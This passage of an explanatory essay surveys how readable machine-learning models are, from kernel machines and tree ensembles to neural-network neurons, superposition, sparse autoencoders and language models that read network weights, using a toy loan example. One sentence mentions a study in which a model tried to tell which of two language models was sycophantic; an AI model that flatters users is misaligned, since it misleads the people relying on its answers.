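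Soto-Larrosa and colleagues study a family of polynomial kernels for which the function can be written out in full, exactly and with a finite number of terms. Even then, six inputs with powers up to the fifth give 46,656 coefficients. The researchers group the coefficients by how many inputs each one involves and by its total degree, then report each group's share of the function's overall size. In a test on four artificial problems, classifiers with matched accuracy had very different shares. These shares can show an analyst, for example, that a model relies mostly on pairs of inputs, but they describe the whole function and don't explain why the model refused a given applicant.

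To explain one prediction, analysts often look at slopes, meaning how fast the score changes as each input changes a little. Bley and colleagues point out that the score of a Gaussian machine has peaks and dips near the stored cases, so the slope there often does not point toward the decision boundary. In the three-loan model, an applicant with exactly two years with the bank is at the bottom of a dip, where the slope is zero. Judged by the slope, years with the bank have no influence on this refusal, even though they are the only input and one more year would reverse it.

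Bley and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the support vector machine as a neural network that makes the same decisions. Each unit in the first layer compares the new case with a pair of stored cases that had opposite outcomes. Their method then computes attributions with about as much computation as two predictions. The network is no easier to read, though, because even 100 repaid loans and 100 defaults make 10,000 pairs.

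### Linear kernels

With a linear kernel, the weights on past cases do turn into coefficients on inputs. This kernel multiplies the two cases' values input by input and adds the products. Take only the loans at 0 and 2 years. Training gives both of them a weight of 0.5, with an offset of 1, so

$$f(x) = 0.5 \times (0 \times x) - 0.5 \times (2 \times x) + 1 = 1 - x$$

The stored cases no longer appear in the calculation, which now has a coefficient of -1 for each year with the bank. A model with more inputs has one coefficient for each and is as easy to read as the loan formula. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Control Group Construction in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) uses these coefficients to compare two linear support vector machines input by input.

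A linear kernel can't replace the Gaussian one in the three-loan model, because no straight line is above zero at 0 and 4 and below zero at 2. *Interpretable Kernels* (2025) proposes a way to recover linear coefficients from models with other kernels, using an approximation when there are more cases than inputs, as there are at almost any bank. But some functions have no useful linear summary. The straight line that best fits the scores +1, -1 and +1 is flat, which would give the model's only input a coefficient of zero.

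Published ratings of support vector machines vary widely. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) gives them 4 out of 5 for interpretability, because people can read the linear ones and trace the influence of individual data points in the others. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025), which assesses methods for police use, rates them moderately explainable with the help of Shapley values. The "not applicable" from Belle and Papantonis is harsher than either and hard to reconcile with the rest of their table. They accept that a nearest-neighbor model, which also classifies by similarity to stored cases, can be transparent if it is simple enough, and the three-loan machine is simple enough too. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because raters have different questions in mind. It is easier to learn from a kernel machine which past cases influenced a prediction than which inputs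 did, and a refused applicant usually wants to know about inputs.

### Random forests: hundreds of trees and one vote

The questions in a decision tree do concern inputs. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, trains many trees on randomly varied versions of the same data and lets them vote. If $h_t(x)$ is 1 when tree t votes yes and 0 when it votes no, a forest of T trees predicts yes when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(x) > \frac{T}{2}$$

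The trees differ because the algorithm adds randomness in two places. First, it gives each tree its own bootstrap sample, drawing cases at random from the training set and putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original set. About a third of the cases are left out of a given sample, while some appear several times. Second, at every branching point, the algorithm picks a few inputs at random and chooses the best question about only those inputs. Breiman lets each tree grow to its full size instead of cutting it back.

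A forest of three small trees shows how the vote works. The applicant is again the one at (3, 2, 5), who has an income of 3, two missed payments and five years with the bank.

| Tree | Rule | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse if more than one missed payment; otherwise grant if income is above 3 | Refuse |
| B | Grant if income is above 5; otherwise grant if more than four years with the bank | Grant |
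| C | Grant if income is above 4; otherwise grant only if there are no missed payments | Refuse |

The forest predicts refusal of the loan by two votes to one. Income and missed payments together are a sufficient reason for this prediction, because with those two fixed, trees A and C vote to refuse whatever the third input is. Clearing the missed payments would change tree C's vote and reverse the decision.

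Now suppose the forest has 500 trees, each up to 15 questions deep, so a prediction takes at most 7,500 comparisons. As with the earlier forest of ten-question trees, an analyst could check every comparison and still not know which facts about the applicant mattered. One reason is the size of the majority. If the forest refuses the applicant by 290 votes to 210, any 39 of the 290 trees could have voted the other way without changing the result, so no single tree, and no comparison inside it, was necessary for the refusal.

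The list also covers only the paths that this applicant took. If the applicant's income rose from 3 to 3.5, some trees would send the case down other branches, to questions not on the list, and their votes could change in either direction. To see the effect of a raise, the analyst has to go back to the trees, each of which can have as many as 32,768 leaves. A forest becomes hard to follow at this point because, although each step is clear, the reasons people ask for depend on how hundreds of trees would vote together in cases that did not occur. Even a computer can struggle to find such reasons for large forests.

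Reading a few of a forest's trees does little to explain its predictions, because the forest gets its accuracy from combining trees that are less accurate on their own. Breiman proves an upper limit on a forest's error that falls as the individual trees get more accurate and as their mistakes become less correlated. The randomness used in building the trees makes each one worse but also makes them err on different cases, so the vote cancels many of the errors. On records of 1,000 German credit applicants, the individual trees were wrong 33.3% of the time and the forest 24.4%. In a simulation with 1,000 weak inputs and ten possible answers, the average tree was wrong 60% of the time and the forest 2.8%.

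Breiman calls a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go", and offers a partial remedy. For each tree, his method takes the cases missing from its bootstrap sample, shuffles the values of one input among them, and counts how many more mistakes the forest makes. An input is important if shuffling it causes many extra mistakes. In one example, a forest of a thousand trees classified 435 members of the US Congress as Republicans or Democrats by their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest trained on that issue alone did about as well as the full one.

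Importance scores are harder to interpret when inputs overlap. In data on diabetes, the second input had the highest importance score, followed by the eighth and the sixth. A forest that used only the second had an error of 29.7%. Adding the eighth lowered the error only to 29.4%, because it carries much of the same information as the second, while adding the sixth instead lowered it to 26.4%. These scores also describe accuracy over all cases, so they don't explain why the forest reached a particular patient's diagnosis.

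### Counting rules

One possible measure of how opaque a forest is is its size. In *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020) trained forests of up to 2,000 trees and remarked that the more trees a forest has, the harder it is to understand. A more refined approach is to write the forest out as a list of rules and count them.

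A simple forest shows what is wrong with this. It has 21 trees, and each asks one yes-or-no question about a different input and votes according to the answer. Written as rules, the forest grants a loan if the answers to questions 1 to 11 are all yes, or if the answers to questions 1 to 10 and 12 are all yes, and so on through every possible set of 11. There are

$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$$

such sets. None of them is redundant, because each covers an applicant who has exactly those 11 yes answers and no others. By the count of rules this is a very opaque model, yet "at least 11 of 21" describes it completely.

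With that phrase, a person can answer questions about any prediction without looking at the rules. For example, the forest accepts an applicant with 13 yes answers. Any 11 of those answers are a sufficient reason for the decision, so there are 78 equally good reasons. Reversing the decision would require changing at least three of the answers to no. If the baseline is an applicant with no yes answers, the 13 answers share the credit equally.

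The length of the shortest full description is a better measure than the number of rules, and it gives the right answer here. But a short description is only useful to people who have it. In the vote of 21 it is obvious, because each input appears in one tree, each tree makes one test and every vote counts the same, so only the total matters. A trained forest tests the same inputs hundreds of times with slightly different thresholds, and the effect of each result depends on the results before it. Such a forest may have a short description too, as the one for Congress nearly did, but the training algorithm does not produce it, so the analyst has to find it.

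### Boosted trees: a sum of corrections

Boosting also combines many trees, but it trains them one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones left. The version in Friedman (2001), *Greedy Function Approximation*, produces the function

$$F(x) = F_0 + \nu \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x)$$

where $F_0$ is a starting value, such as the average outcome, and $h_m$ is the tree added in round m. The learning rate ν is a fraction, often 0.1, that shrinks each tree's contribution so that no single tree corrects too much. When the outcome is a quantity, the algorithm subtracts the current predictions from the true values and fits the next tree to what remains. When the outcome is yes or no, it fits the next tree to the gap between the outcome and the current probability, and in Friedman's version the sum of the trees is half the log-odds.

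Suppose the bank wants to predict what percentage of a loan a customer will repay, and has four past loans to learn from. Each tree contains one question, and the learning rate is 1 to keep the numbers simple. The starting value is the average repayment, 60%.

| Income | Missed payments | Repaid (%) | Error at the start | Error after the income tree | Error after the payments tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
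| 2 | 0 | 50 | -10 | 0 | -10 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 | -10 | 0 | +10 |
| 6 | 0 | 90 | +30 | +20 | +10 |
| 6 | 3 | 50 | -10 | -20 | -10 |

The algorithm first splits the loans on income, though missed payments would work equally well. The average error is -10 for the two low earners and +10 for the two high earners, so the first tree adds those amounts to their predictions. The remaining errors average +10 for customers with no missed payments and -10 for customers with three, and the next tree adds these amounts. The model is now the sum of 60, plus or minus 10 for income, and plus or minus 10 for missed payments.

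After that, another one-question tree can't improve the fit, because the errors in each group average zero whether the algorithm groups the loans by income or by missed payments. The remaining errors come from an interaction between the two. In these data, a clean record goes with a higher repaid share only for customers who also have a high income, and a sum of separate effects can't represent that. A tree that splits on income and then on missed payments has a leaf for each of the four loans, so it can fit them all exactly.

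The payments tree also shows why the trees in a boosted model are hard to read one at a time. It predicts the error left by the starting value and the income tree, not repayment itself. In a model of 500 trees, the 300th predicts the error that remains after the first 299. Each tree in a random forest predicts the outcome itself, whereas the output of a late tree in a boosted model means nothing for an applicant without the rest of the sum.

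### Tree depth and interaction

If every tree in a boosted model splits only once, all the trees that split on income add up to a single stepped curve, and the same goes for every other input. The reader can then interpret one graph per input instead of each tree, so a thousand trees on three inputs reduce to three graphs. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, point this out and draw the ten curves of a model they had trained on simulated data. The curves had roughly the shape of the formula that generated the data. Such a model is an additive model, like the ones Räz describes, and a lender could give it to a regulator as a short set of charts.

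The same paper shows that such models miss effects that depend on two inputs together. On another simulated problem, where pairs of inputs affected the outcome in this way, boosting with one-question trees was wrong at least 35% of the time. With four-leaf trees, the error fell to 13.4%.

The number of inputs that can interact in a boosted model is at most the depth of its trees. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, derive this limit by rewriting the model as a sum over all the leaves of all its trees. A leaf adds its value to the prediction if a case passes every test on the path to it. In a tree of depth d, the path has at most d tests, so it involves at most d inputs. Adding up the leaves that involve the same inputs gives one curve for each input, one two-way chart for each pair, and so on, up to terms that involve d inputs.

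Friedman bases the limit on leaves instead: in a tree with J leaves, at most J - 1 inputs can interact. Both limits hold, so the lower one applies. A tree with two levels and four leaves has three questions, possibly about three different inputs, so Friedman's limit is three. But each path contains only two of those questions, so the inputs interact at most in pairs.

For a model with 24 inputs, as in the German credit records, the largest possible number of curves and charts grows quickly with depth:

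| Depth of the trees | Most inputs that can interact | Most curves and charts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,324 |
| 5 | 5 | 55,454 |
| 24 | 24 | 16,777,215 |

Real models usually need fewer, because many combinations of inputs never occur together on a path. A hundred trees of depth 2 have at most 400 leaves between them. The bigger difficulty is the charts themselves. A reader can take in a curve for one input or a heat map for two. For three inputs, Yang and colleagues suggest fixing one of them and plotting the others. With four or more, the tables behind the charts often get too large even for a computer to process, so they limit their method to trees of depth 3. Somewhere around this depth, a reader of boosted trees loses the thread. (There is also the matter of how to divide a shared effect between the curves and the charts, which affects every additive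 decomposition.)

A forest's vote count is also a sum over trees, so the same limit applies. The limit is little help in practice, because Breiman's trees grow to full size and their paths can involve a large share of the inputs.

These results explain why published descriptions of boosting contradict one another. Friedman's abstract calls the models "interpretable", and the paper recommends its tools for reading them especially when the trees are small. The insurance paper *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024) calls boosted models with deep trees complex black boxes and says that trees of depth 1 make them transparent. It also describes a version that adds selected pairs of inputs using trees of depth 2, which an insurer can print as a lookup table.

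Developers have a reason to choose deeper trees, which are often more accurate. Friedman tried five tree sizes on 100 simulated functions of ten inputs. Trees with two leaves were the most accurate for eight of the functions, but on average their errors were 23.2% higher than those of the best size. A developer can change the depth in one line of code, so a regulator who knows only that a lender uses boosted trees can't tell whether the whole model would fit on 24 graphs or would need thousands of charts, too many to draw.

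## How deep networks reach a prediction, and how far their parts can be read

Forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many small models that each work directly on the applicant's inputs. A deep neural network calculates in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. The questions in a tree are about things like income or missed payments, but most of the numbers inside a deep network describe quantities that emerged in training and have no name. Researchers disagree about how many of these quantities people can understand.

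### A network with two hidden units

Suppose the invented bank asks two credit agencies whether an applicant has ever defaulted on a loan. When exactly one of them reports a default, a clerk has to find out which agency is right. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first agency reports a default and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ be the same for the second agency. A small network can then pick out the cases for the clerk:

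$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$\text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The hidden units, or neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$ form a hidden layer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and an offset, and applies an activation function to the total. The activation function here turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The four weights into the hidden layer are all 1, the offsets are 0 and -1, and the weights from the hidden layer to the output are 1 and -2.

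| First agency | Second agency | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network needs the activation function. Without it, the output would be $(x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which simplifies to $2 - x_1 - x_2$ and is highest when neither agency reports a default. Any stack of layers without activation functions similarly reduces to a single weighted sum. No weighted sum can detect disagreement, because its outputs for the two cases of disagreement add up to the same total as its outputs for the two cases of agreement, and the bank needs those totals to be 2 and 0.

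Larger networks repeat the same steps. With two hidden layers, the function is

$$f(x) = W_3 \max\bigl(0,\; W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\bigr) + b_3$$

where each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of offsets. The formula is about as short as the one for a forest, but in a large language model the tables hold billions of numbers.

### Different weights, same function

In the loan formula, the coefficient -0.5 is the effect of one more missed payment. A single weight in a network has no such meaning, because very different sets of weights can produce the same function.

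One way to change the weights is to reverse the order of the hidden units. The offsets change from 0 and -1 to -1 and 0, and the outgoing weights become -2 and 1, but each applicant's output stays the same. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, all of which give the same function.

Another way is to rescale a unit. Multiply the incoming weights and the offset of $h_2$ by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

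$$h_2' = \max(0,\; 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 0.2\,h_2'$$

If both agencies report a default, $h_2'$ is 10 and the output is 2 - 2 = 0, as before. An analyst might think that this unit dominated the network after seeing only its incoming weight of 10, or that it hardly mattered after seeing only its outgoing weight of -0.2. The product of the weights along the route from $x_1$ through this unit to the output is -2 in both versions, so it is more informative than either weight alone.

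Analysts could remove the ambiguity by agreeing on a standard order and scale for the units. They would still need to know what the units represent, because each weight only describes how one unit affects another.

### Formulas that hold in one region

Suppose the agencies now report the probability of a past default, as a number from 0 to 1. If the two numbers add up to less than 1, $h_2$ is zero and the output is $x_1 + x_2$; if they add up to more, the output is $2 - x_1 - x_2$. The output's slope with respect to each number is therefore +1 in the first region and -1 in the second.

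An applicant with reports of 0.3 and 0.4 gets an output of 0.7, and one with 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.6. If the first agency raises its figure for each by 0.1, the first applicant's output rises to 0.8 and the second's falls to 0.5. Both regional formulas are exact and as readable as the loan formula, but neither works outside its own region. For an applicant with two reports of 1, the first formula gives 2, but the network gives 0. An attribution that compares this applicant with one who has two reports of 0 has to take both regions into account.

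Every network with this activation function divides its inputs into regions according to which units are on, meaning above zero. Within a region, an analyst can multiply out the weights to get an exact linear formula for the prediction. But one layer of 32 units allows up to 4.3 billion on-off combinations, though many may never occur. The formula for a refused applicant doesn't show how far its region extends, and the smallest change that would reverse the refusal may move the applicant into another region.

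### Learned quantities and superposition

In the agency network, $h_1$ is the number of agencies that report a default, and $h_2$ is the number beyond the first. These units have clear meanings because a person chose the weights for a known task. Training only adjusts weights to reduce error, so it need not produce units whose meanings people can identify.

Some trained units have clear meanings. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, researchers found neurons that detect curves. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats, pieces of code and proper names, depending on the context.

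The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. For example, suppose a layer has two units, whose values can be negative, and must pass on three rare facts about an applicant:

| Fact | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1 | 0 |
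| Moved house this month | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| Has a guarantor | -0.5 | -0.87 |

When several facts are true, their patterns add up. The next layer checks for a fact by multiplying each of the two units' values by the matching number in that fact's pattern, adding the products and setting any negative result to zero. If self-employment is the only true fact, the result is 1 for self-employment and 0 for the other two facts, which is correct. If the applicant has also just moved, the result is only 0.5 for each of the two true facts. If all three facts are true, their patterns cancel and the result is 0 for every fact.

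According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, superposition requires that each concept be rare and that the network tolerate some interference. If each of the three facts is true of one applicant in a hundred, independently, two or more are true of only about three applicants in 10,000. The network then represents an extra fact but makes a few errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews how wide a layer must be for superposition to work. If the next layer uses one fixed weighted sum per concept, the required width grows almost with the square of the number of concepts present at once. More elaborate methods of reading the concepts can work with a width proportional to that number.

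Under superposition, an explanation in terms of single neurons would be misleading. The first unit above is involved in all three facts, so its value alone isn't enough to tell which of them is true.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose two units represent only two facts, one with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and the other with (-0.8, 0.6). Both units respond to both facts, but the facts do not outnumber the units, and the next layer can recover each fact without interference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point and still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

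### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition does occur, one remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to separate the overlapping patterns. It takes the values of a layer, turns them into a much longer list of numbers, and reconstructs the original values from that list. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the use of many nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will then correspond to one concept.

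According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), researchers first used the method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and later to extract about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

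It is hard to tell whether the features are the right ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that nobody has a list of the true concepts in a realistic model to check the features against. They propose comparing the features, on specific tasks, with ones that researchers build from concepts they already know. The autoencoder also only approximates the layer, so part of the reason for a single prediction may be in what it fails to reconstruct.

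### The dispute over "already clean" networks

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence, which Cammarata had helped to find, and that researchers can study neurons directly. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes one example, in which the neuron that responds to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

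Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, whereas 99% to 100% were in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts rather than a mix of unrelated ones, so a single neuron covered many kinds of car. If this result holds up, some of the difficulty of reading older networks came from their design rather than from deep learning in general.

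The most widely discussed figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in this model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats the two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with one main job could be lower, since a neuron's two poles may have different jobs.

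The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job that expanded, but someone else might count two or three. He says the percentage changes with such choices and with how many weak activations the auditor includes, and warns against treating it as precise. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The newer models and tools explain some of the difference, but the two figures are also based on different standards, so comparing them doesn't show how much more readable networks have become.

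Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because a person can know what most parts of a machine respond to and still understand very little of what those parts do together.

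In November, Goodfire published more detailed measurements of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text through only some of its blocks of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom mentions a neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

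*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. But a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in only about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. How often this overlap occurs matters more for explaining a single prediction than how many functions a neuron has overall, because a neuron with several functions causes little confusion if it performs one at a time and the analyst can tell which.

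These findings concern neurons, and superposition could still occur elsewhere in a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors thinks compression is much more necessary there than in the neurons, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

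### How many neurons one prediction needs

Even if every neuron had a clear description, an analyst would still need to know how many of them contributed to a prediction. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the blocks they studied, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depended mostly on the strongest activations in those blocks.

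inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed per token, a token being a word or part of a word. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
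| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

An analyst who spent five seconds on each description would need about 260 hours to read the descriptions of the 187,000 neurons behind one token from the largest Qwen3 model in the table. If Cammarata's percentages also held for that model, nobody would yet understand roughly 4,000 to 7,000 of those neurons.

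These counts probably overstate the work needed for some questions. They give the number of neurons needed to preserve a model's predictions in general, but explaining why the model chose one word over another may require far fewer. According to the post, the research organization Transluce showed in 2025 that small circuits of neurons can reproduce a model's behavior on a task. The post does not yet test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

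A network of clearly labeled neurons would resemble the forest of 500 trees, which is decomposable in Lipton's sense but not simulatable. If Cammarata is right, large networks may be decomposable too. That would be an advance, because analysts could look for reasons in the model itself instead of in an approximation of it. They would still have to identify which of many thousands of understood parts were responsible for a given prediction. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

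### Language models that read weights

Computers do not have a human reader's limits, and in November 2026 *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model could read a network's weights directly. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks that they had trained to play simple computer games. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks, but it correctly named all four games. For a network of 17,253 weights, it answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence.

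Critics replied that the layout of the networks had made the task easier. Each network's input was a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, and the prompt labeled each channel by its role, such as the agent or the moving objects. The first layer has 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect directly to a labeled square of the grid. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used a few lines of code to calculate how strongly the first layer responds to each square and drew the result as a heat map. In the map for Breakout, the agent's squares form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. The calculation combines the weights of all 32 units, so the order of the units doesn't affect the map.

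A less advanced model also showed this ability. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to an open model on a laptop, and the model named three of the games after about 45 to 65 minutes each. A replication by the Alan Turing Institute found that accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so the answers do depend on the weights. But naming a game only requires recognizing a broad pattern, while explaining why the network moved its paddle left at a particular moment would require following the calculation through every layer.

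Takehi and colleagues also reported that Astra had repaired a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing 0.016% of its weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the report had mixed two techniques. Astra read raw weights without tools only for networks of up to 172,000 weights. For every real language model, it wrote and ran Python code, and for the mathematics repair it could also run the model on practice problems.

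Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers the repair well measured but notes that it stopped the model from getting stuck in loops without adding mathematical ability. Maier also points out that Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), even though it could run code. It succeeded only after the researchers let it see which words the models attended to in texts it chose. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, found a similar limit across 42 tasks. The agents they tested could read small networks but could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

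### Computation and access to weights

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested separately whether Astra benefited from seeing the weights and from being able to calculate. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. In some of the simulations they planted an unusual relationship, such as a risk that started to climb once a laboratory value passed 6, or one that rose only when two values were both high. The laboratory values had no medical names, so Astra could not guess the relationship from medical knowledge.

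Astra had to explain the network and write a surrogate, a simpler formula that imitated the network's predictions. A relationship counted as recovered if it had the right direction in the surrogate and was at least half as strong there as in the network. Astra had either the weights in its prompt and no tools, or a calculator that could run code. Through the calculator, it could get either the weights and the network's predictions or only the predictions. The table shows how often Astra recovered the planted relationship, and a dash marks a test that Liu and Yang did not run. For the figures without tools, Astra was given a plain one-sentence instruction.

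| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra did worse than one would expect from its result of four out of six. At a network size of 3,457 weights, it recovered the relationship between two laboratory values in only one run of three, and repeated runs on the same network often gave very different answers. On networks with no planted relationship, some of its surrogates predicted the network's output less accurately than a constant would have. A more detailed instruction made those surrogates much better, but Astra still recovered the planted relationships in only four runs of six.

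Astra explained in its replies that it could not carry out the long calculation it had planned, so it worked out the slopes at a single point, for a patient aged 60 with average laboratory values, and used them as a formula for everyone. The slopes were correct at that point. Using them for everyone was the same mistake as using $x_1 + x_2$ for an applicant whom both agencies report, except that these networks use a smooth activation function, so the slopes change gradually instead of at a boundary. A formula with one fixed slope per input also cannot represent a risk that rises only when two values are high together.

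When Astra succeeded without tools, it was not just matching patterns in the numbers. Liu and Yang took two networks of 105 weights, reordered their hidden units, and reversed the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights of half the units, which leaves the function unchanged with this activation function. Astra found the same relationships as before, at almost the same strength.

With the calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks that had no such relationship. It did equally well whether it had the weights or only the predictions, both in these runs and when it audited a network for errors affecting one group of patients. For these questions, hiding the network's workings made no measurable difference as long as Astra could query the network and calculate.

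Only one of the tasks Liu and Yang gave Astra required the weights: correcting a network by editing it. Astra did worst on this task. In its best attempts with the calculator, it raised the predicted risk for the wrongly scored patients by nearly the right amount, but it also changed other patients' predictions more than the request allowed. A short script that used no language model did slightly better in 0.2 seconds.

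The largest of these networks had only 20 inputs, far smaller than a language model, and the planted relationships had simple forms. A surrogate also describes what a network computes without identifying the quantities inside it, so the study doesn't show whether neurons are readable. An accurate surrogate doesn't show that a relationship is real, either. On networks with no planted relationship, Astra listed three to eight unexpected effects per run when using the calculator. These effects were small, and Astra reported their sizes correctly, but they were accidents of training and gave a doctor no information about patients.

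## Non-linear functions and interacting inputs

Astra's mistake of using one patient's slopes as a formula for everyone suggests a general argument for why black-box predictions are hard to explain:

1. An explanation of a prediction names the effect of each input.
2. In a non-linear function, the effect of an input varies from place to place.
3. No single number can state an effect that varies.

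A list of numbers, one per input, cannot explain how a non-linear function behaves, but a few graphs of the inputs' effects are enough to explain some non-linear functions.

### Curves that add up

Suppose the bank finds that the first few years with a customer tell it more than later ones, and changes the last term of its loan formula to a curve:

$$\text{score} = -2 + 0.8 \times \text{income} - 0.5 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.1 \times \sqrt{\text{years with the bank}}$$

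The first year now adds 0.1 to the score and the tenth adds only 0.016. This is one of the additive models Räz describes, and a reader can use the curve for any applicant without knowing their income or missed payments.

All three kinds of explanation still work. The applicant at (3, 2, 5) scores -0.38 and would score only -0.15 with twenty years at the bank, so income and missed payments are still a sufficient reason for the refusal. Clearing the missed payments still reverses the refusal. The attribution for years with the bank is the height of the curve at 5 minus its height at the average applicant's 10, which is -0.09. The rule is similar when the baseline is a whole population. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) state in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, in an additive model, an input's Shapley value is the height of its curve for this applicant minus the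 curve's average height.

Curvature alone therefore does not prevent explanation. A reader could look up any point on a very jagged curve, even if the curve were hard to remember.

### When one input changes the effect of another

Interactions between inputs make a model harder to explain than non-linearity alone does. If the effect of income depends on the number of missed payments, which runs from 0 to 6, the bank needs seven graphs for income instead of one. If the effect depends on six other inputs with five possible values each, the bank needs 15,625 graphs.

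The small network that compared two credit agencies is an extreme case. Its output is 1 when exactly one agency reports a default, and for inputs of 0 and 1 a single formula gives the same result:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

A report of a default from the first agency raises the output by 1 if the second agency reports nothing and lowers it by 1 if the second agency also reports a default. The effect of the first report therefore depends on the second.

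### Splitting a function into effects
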